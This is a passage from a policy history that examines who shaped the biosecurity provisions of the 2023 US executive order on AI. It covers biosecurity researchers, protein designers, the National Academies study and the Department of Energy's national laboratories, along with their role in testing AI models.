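Sandbrink separated these tools from chatbots because chatbots mainly help people who lack expertise, while design tools mainly help people who already have it and might eventually let them create a pathogen worse than any in nature. He wanted urgent action on chatbots, including outside testing before release. He considered the risks from design tools still "ill-defined", so he recommended that developers and governments monitor them and consider restricting access to some tools.

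The order divided the subject similarly. It called for chatbot developers' test results on whether their models would help non-state actors, and it commissioned a study of models trained on biological data. Sandbrink's definition also includes the phrase "trained on biological data", but the wording is too ordinary to prove that the drafters had read him, and they never used the term he gave the category.

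He is also unlikely to have been a source for the order's threshold of 10^23 operations for sequence models. He thought it was unclear whether large models trained only on sequences would greatly improve biological design, or whether that would take more specialised tools and data on what the sequences do.

Sandbrink introduced his definition with the words "I define", and no earlier definition of the same category has turned up. But similar wording was already in use, or soon would be. NTI reported that participants at its annual biosecurity meeting, held in Cambridge, England, from 31 May to 2 June 2023, had discussed "safeguarding AI-enabled biodesign tools". NTI wrote this after the meeting, so the participants may have used different words. In November 2023 Kuiken defined "biological design tools" more broadly, to cover any methods that help people design or understand biological processes.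 Under that definition a design tool need not use AI, and a writer could easily have arrived at the phrase without Sandbrink.

Sandbrink contributed the contrast with chatbots. By the time of the order, it had become a standard way for biosecurity specialists to divide the subject, so it is hard to tell who passed it to the White House.

### What reached officials second-hand

Information from protein designers reached the White House by one documented route. Sandbrink learned about the design tools at least partly from the papers in which their makers described them. The Institute for Progress drew on Sandbrink's work, and in a July 2023 comment it asked OSTP to consider restricting the riskiest tools. So the information had passed through a biosecurity researcher and a think tank, whose main interest was in how people might misuse the tools.

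Sandbrink thought that wasn't enough, and wrote that both biosecurity experts and the tools' developers should inform government policy. But none of the three people he thanked by name came from Baker's laboratory. One was Nicole Wheeler, a microbiologist who later co-wrote NTI's October report on AI and the life sciences. Open Philanthropy funded Sandbrink's doctoral research, so the foundation had supported this part of the debate as well.

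NTI was another possible go-between. More than 35 people from industry, universities, governments and other organisations attended its Cambridge meeting, where designers could have talked to officials directly. NTI did not name the attendees in its account or say whether any American officials were there.

The experts Wheeler and her co-authors interviewed for their October report disagreed about how dangerous the various AI tools were and which was the worst, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI* (2023). An official who heard about this disagreement early would have had a reason to commission a study, but not much help in choosing a number.

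At the report's launch, Wheeler warned that officials could underestimate the risk by looking at each tool in isolation. She gave the example of a chatbot that could operate a design tool and a laboratory robot. The order's clauses on biological models did not mention such combinations, though its reporting rules partly covered them by including chatbots' use of other software.

### The commitments of March 2024

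Protein designers became much more visible after the order was signed. In its October press release, the Institute for Protein Design said it would help write voluntary guidelines for the field. The guidelines appeared in March 2024, and more than 100 researchers had signed them by their launch at a protein design conference in Boston, according to GeekWire (2024).

UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* traces the statement to discussions "during and after" the Seattle meeting. Signatories from more than 20 countries promised to avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse. Baker called the statement "a crucial step for the scientific community". Researchers who work on Rosetta, a widely used family of protein modelling programs, led the effort, according to Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools*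 (2024).

Two of the promises were quite specific. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, signatories must report research practices that worry them and buy synthetic DNA only from providers that meet the industry's screening standards. The second closely resembles the condition that the order, five months earlier, had told federal agencies to attach to research grants.

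The order may therefore have influenced the designers, rather than the other way around. American scientists with federal grants would soon have to buy from approved providers anyway, so the promise changed little for them. It was a bigger commitment for signatories in other countries, because the order affected them only if they had American funding.

But the institute probably got the idea independently of the order. Specialists in DNA screening had attended the Seattle meeting, and the day after the signing the institute was already discussing stronger security with the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the companies' screening group. The White House and the designers probably both adopted a proposal that biosecurity experts had been making for years. The order may have made it easier to get so many signatures.

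The designers' approach also differed from the order's reporting rules because it relied on individual scientists to behave responsibly and on DNA companies to catch those who didn't.

### The National Academies study

The order eventually gave academic scientists a formal role through a National Academies study, which section 4.4(a) called for and the Defense Department sponsored. The report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, came out in March 2025, almost two months after Trump revoked the order.

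Lynda Stuart, a co-chair of the study, was executive director of the Institute for Protein Design when it held the Seattle meeting. She had left by the time she presented the report, according to her slides (Stuart, *AI and Biodesign*). The institute says more than 1,800 experts informed the study.

Stuart's appointment is good evidence that the National Academies valued protein designers' knowledge, but it doesn't show who had asked for the study in 2023. The designers had an obvious reason to want the study, since it might have shown the government that their tools were less dangerous than people feared, but so did officials who found the experts divided.

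By then, the designers were also sending their views directly to the government. In January 2025, Rosetta Commons (2025) announced a formal comment on the safety of chemical and biological AI models, responding to a government request for information. The group had gathered opinions at two conferences in 2024 and through a survey. The same month, designers and policy experts met to build on the 2024 commitments. Their recommendations, published as *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, again covered DNA screening.

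### How much the missing evidence proves

Since the Seattle meeting, protein designers have publicised their policy work through press releases, a signed statement and a formal comment. This makes the earlier silence slightly stronger evidence that the institute sent the White House no proposal in the summer of 2023, because it would probably have mentioned one by now.

Before Seattle, though, the field had no organised position on AI safety to publicise. A designer who advised the White House would probably have done so privately, as an individual. An official could have made one phone call to find out how much computing power the largest protein models used, and neither person on the call would have had much reason to mention it later.

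The wording of the order suggests that no protein designer checked it carefully. Its biological threshold did not cover university laboratories like Baker's or structure-based tools like RFdiffusion. A designer would very likely have noticed both gaps, but might have been happy to leave them there.

Some of the records that could settle the question may already be available. PCAST's *2023 meetings* links to the public's written comments, and the responses to OSTP's request for information would show whether any designers had written in. The invitations to the Seattle meeting would show when the institute first contacted officials. The most useful records would be the emails and calendars of McKelvey and OSTP's biosecurity staff from the summer of 2023, when someone in the government may have been asking how large a protein model had to be before it was worth reporting.

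## What part did the national laboratories play?

Order 14110 put the Department of Energy in charge of building tests of whether AI models could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The department owns 17 national laboratories, and it had publicly asked for a similar role seven weeks before Biden signed the order. But no public record shows that anyone at the laboratories wrote the biological provisions.

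### The work the order assigned

The Department of Energy's main assignment was clause 4.1(b), on evaluation tools, testbeds and guardrails. It doesn't mention the national laboratories, but they do much of the department's research. The clause required the Secretary of Energy to consult "private AI laboratories", meaning companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with academics, civil society and outside evaluators. Homeland Security had to consult Energy Department experts for its report on AI and weapons.

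The order, as published in the Federal Register, also made the Secretary of Energy one of the officials to consult on the reporting thresholds, the DNA screening framework and the security reviews of federal data. Six weeks after the signing, Helena Fu, who ran the Department of Energy's office for critical and emerging technologies, told a House committee that the department's new duties included helping to "identify the technical conditions" for models that companies had to report (Fu, 2023, *Testimony of Helena Fu*). All this consultation was scheduled for after the signing, so it can't explain the default threshold of 10^23 operations or anything else in the order's text.

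### Why the Department of Energy?

Secrecy was probably the main reason, because a tester has to know real nuclear weapons information to judge whether a chatbot is revealing it, and most people at AI companies don't. David Turk, the deputy secretary of energy, made this argument about security threats in general. In *Testimony of Deputy Secretary David Turk* (2023), he wrote that industry alone "cannot be fully aware of the relevant risks", because intelligence and national security agencies hold much of the information. His department has its own intelligence branch and was already using AI in its nuclear weapons work.

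The department also operated four of the world's ten fastest publicly tested supercomputers. Rick Stevens, who directed computing and life sciences at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, told senators that more than 1,000 large language models were in circulation in the United States and over 100 in China. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he said people could not test that many by hand, and he wanted supercomputers and other AI systems to do much of the testing.

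The case for giving the department the biological tests was weaker, because much information about pathogens is public and, as Turk acknowledged, other agencies already had biodefence programmes. The White House could reasonably have chosen one of those agencies. But the department's laboratories also employed biologists, and a witness from Hewlett Packard Enterprise told the same hearing that researchers at Lawrence Livermore had used simulations to narrow a vast number of possible COVID-19 antibodies to 20 in a few weeks. The White House may have preferred to put all the weapons tests in one place and build on what the department was already doing for nuclear weapons.

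### The laboratories' report of May 2023

The laboratories set out their plans for AI five months before the order, in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (Carter, Feddema and colleagues, 2023), which drew on workshops held in 2022. The six people who led the work came from six laboratories, including the three that design nuclear weapons: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

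The report is mostly a research plan. It covers using AI to design materials, run experiments, control complex machines and write software, and it argues that the Department of Energy needs more computing power to stay ahead of other countries. The executive summary says that public chatbots had created a pressing need to understand language models' new abilities and risks, and it quotes an open letter's concern that AI could "empower bad actors with new tools". But the summary mentions neither biological weapons nor any plan for the laboratories to test companies' models, so it has little in common with clause 4.1(b).

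### The September hearing

The Senate energy committee's hearing on 7 September 2023 is much better evidence. Joe Manchin, the chair, opened it by describing the MIT class in which students asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. He then asked Turk and Stevens what the department and its laboratories could do about such dangers.

Turk called the MIT study "a real eye-opener" and pointed out that the laboratories also worked for other agencies, including on biodefence. Stevens wanted automated testing, so that someone could say a given model "doesn't know how to build a pandemic". He also wanted basic research on alignment, which means making models act reliably in line with human values. He said nobody yet knew how to do that. Anna Puglisi of CSET cautioned that a great deal of biology lies between having a genetic sequence and causing large-scale harm.

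Both men had also raised biological risk in writing. Turk included biological weapons in a list of six kinds of weapon that AI might affect. Stevens (2023), in *Testimony of Rick Stevens*, warned that a small group working in secret with powerful AI could develop "a novel chemical, biological, or cyber threat". He offered the department as a "trusted neutral party" that could work out how to assess other developers' models and share the methods with regulators. Neither man's written testimony mentions DNA screening or a computing threshold, so any influence the testimony had was probably on the testing clause.

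| Clause 4.1(b) of the order | Turk's and Stevens's testimony |
|---|---|
| Tools to evaluate whether models can generate threatening outputs | Turk: the department was already analysing model outputs with industry, for nuclear threats |
| Guardrails to reduce the risks | Turk: it was also developing safeguards, again for nuclear threats |
| Tools able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI's abilities | Stevens: assess the risks of both current and future models |
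| AI testbeds | Stevens: testbeds for AI hardware only |
| Nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure and energy-security threats | Turk: autonomous, biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological and cyber weapons |
| Use existing solutions and available funds | Both: a large new national effort |

The first two rows are the closest match. Turk wrote that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, was working with industry "to analyze AI model outputs and to develop safeguards". Clause 4.1(b) reads like an extension of that programme to biology, chemistry and energy infrastructure. Whoever drafted it probably had a description of the NNSA's work, and the department was the obvious source.

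The list of threats in the clause also suggests that the drafter had the department in mind. It includes energy security, which is the department's business, but leaves out cyberweapons and autonomous weapons, which were on Turk's list. Someone listing the main dangers of AI would be very unlikely to omit hacking, though the drafter may have meant "critical infrastructure" to cover some of it.

Still, Turk was a senior member of the administration, and a draft of section 4 very probably existed by September. He may have known that the order would expand the nuclear programme and described the department's work accordingly. His testimony is good evidence that the department wanted this job, but not that it suggested the clause.

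### Testing before the order

The only testing of AI companies' models that Turk described as already under way was the NNSA's nuclear work. Gryphon Scientific ran the documented biological tests that preceded the order, for Anthropic and other developers. The laboratories could not have persuaded the White House with biological results of their own unless they had done secret tests.

The national laboratories had begun to think about how to test models more generally. Stevens told the September hearing that they had set up working groups on risk assessment for large AI models, and that NIST was taking part (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, *Sen. Cantwell Witness Q&A*, 2023). Section 4.1 of the order later required NIST and the Department of Energy to coordinate their work on AI safety. The drafters may simply have written down an existing arrangement.

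In December, Fu told the House committee that the department was "conducting AI red-teaming tests", but she did not say which risks the tests covered. She was also more cautious than Turk about the nuclear work. He had said the NNSA was developing safeguards with industry, while she said it would "inform potential future development of mitigations".

### Argonne's model of virus genomes

The laboratories also knew how to build the kind of model that the order's biological threshold was meant to cover. Turk's testimony describes a prize-winning language model that an Argonne team developed with universities and hardware companies. The model was trained on virus genomes to study how the COVID-19 virus evolved. It appears to be the model that Anima Anandkumar presented to the president's science advisers in May 2023.

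People who had trained such a model could easily have told an official how many operations it took. They also had machines that could reach the threshold. In the laboratories' May report, Carter and colleagues listed Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Frontier supercomputer at 1,102 petaflops, or about 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed it would perform 10^23 operations in about 25 hours. This estimate is rough, because real training runs use different kinds of arithmetic and don't keep a machine fully busy.

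This makes the laboratories a plausible source for the 10^23 figure, arguably more plausible than RAND or the AI companies, whose public proposals had no separate threshold for biology. But it is only a possibility, because Turk presented the genome model as a scientific success rather than a danger, and there is no record that anyone at the White House asked Argonne about thresholds.

### From the NSC to the department

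Fu is the clearest example of an official who moved between the White House and the department. She had been a director for technology and national security at the NSC, where she worked on cooperation with allies, according to the Department of Energy's *Helena Fu*. She had also led work on research security at OSTP. These jobs would have given her contacts in two of the offices most likely to have written section 4.4, but neither job was about biosecurity, and nothing connects her with the drafting.

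She had moved to the department by 26 October 2023, four days before the signing. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *SEAB Public Meeting Agenda* (2023) lists her as moderator of two AI panels on 26 October. Stevens and Jason Pruet of Los Alamos spoke on the first, and representatives of OpenAI and Nvidia spoke on the second.

*AI for Science, Energy and Security* (Stevens, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides apparently prepared for that meeting, lists "Biosecurity and Novel Agents" among AI's risks to global security. The summary of the May report, by the same six leaders, was less explicit. Like many other people, the leaders of the laboratories' AI work had evidently become more concerned about biology during the year. But Biden went through the order with his aides on the day of the meeting, so the slides came too late to affect it.

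### Did the department ask for the job?

Agencies often ask for tasks while a presidential order is being drafted, because they can point to those tasks later when they ask Congress for money. The Department of Energy had good reason to do this in 2023. At the September hearing, Turk asked senators to consider a new AI programme called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST). Stevens wanted an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and said he believed the department was "the only agency that can do this". Nextgov (2023) headlined its report with the officials' claim that their agency could lead federal research on AI.

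These were requests to Congress, though. Any comments the department made on the draft order are not public, so there is no direct evidence of what it asked the White House for.

The wording of clause 4.1(b) only partly supports the theory. The clause gave the department an important role, but it limited the work to available funds and twice directed the Secretary to use existing solutions. A department hoping for a bigger budget would be unlikely to propose the second restriction. That restriction sounds more like the work of budget officials, or of someone who didn't want the department to duplicate tests that companies and NIST were developing. My best guess is that the White House chose the department because of its nuclear work, the department was glad to accept, and somebody else kept the cost down.

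The lack of evidence means less here than it does for RAND, whose role both journalists and a senator investigated. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at DOE* (2024) called the Department of Energy's part in national AI policy "vastly understudied". The department could also have sent suggestions to the White House through ordinary government channels, without publishing a proposal or meeting anyone in public.

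### What the laboratories gained afterwards

The laboratories' influence is easier to see after the order was signed. Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished the report on AI and weapons required by section 4.4(a) in late April 2024, and the department published it on 21 June. If Homeland Security consulted the Department of Energy's experts, as the order required, they contributed to the government's first formal assessment of which AI models might help someone make a biological weapon.

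The national laboratories would have shared this role with others. Some of the DHS report's recommendations built on the voluntary commitments AI companies made in July 2023, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. At a June 2024 CSET event, specialists welcomed the order's use of studies but wanted future ones to compare what people could do with and without AI tools. The laboratories were well equipped to run such comparisons.

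Testing commercial models was harder to arrange. The order gave the department no power to make a company hand one over, so it needed volunteers. In July 2024, more than eight months after Biden signed the order, OpenAI and Los Alamos announced that they would study how well GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, could help people with practical work in a biology laboratory. The study gave a national laboratory a direct role in measuring the kind of risk that had worried the order's drafters.
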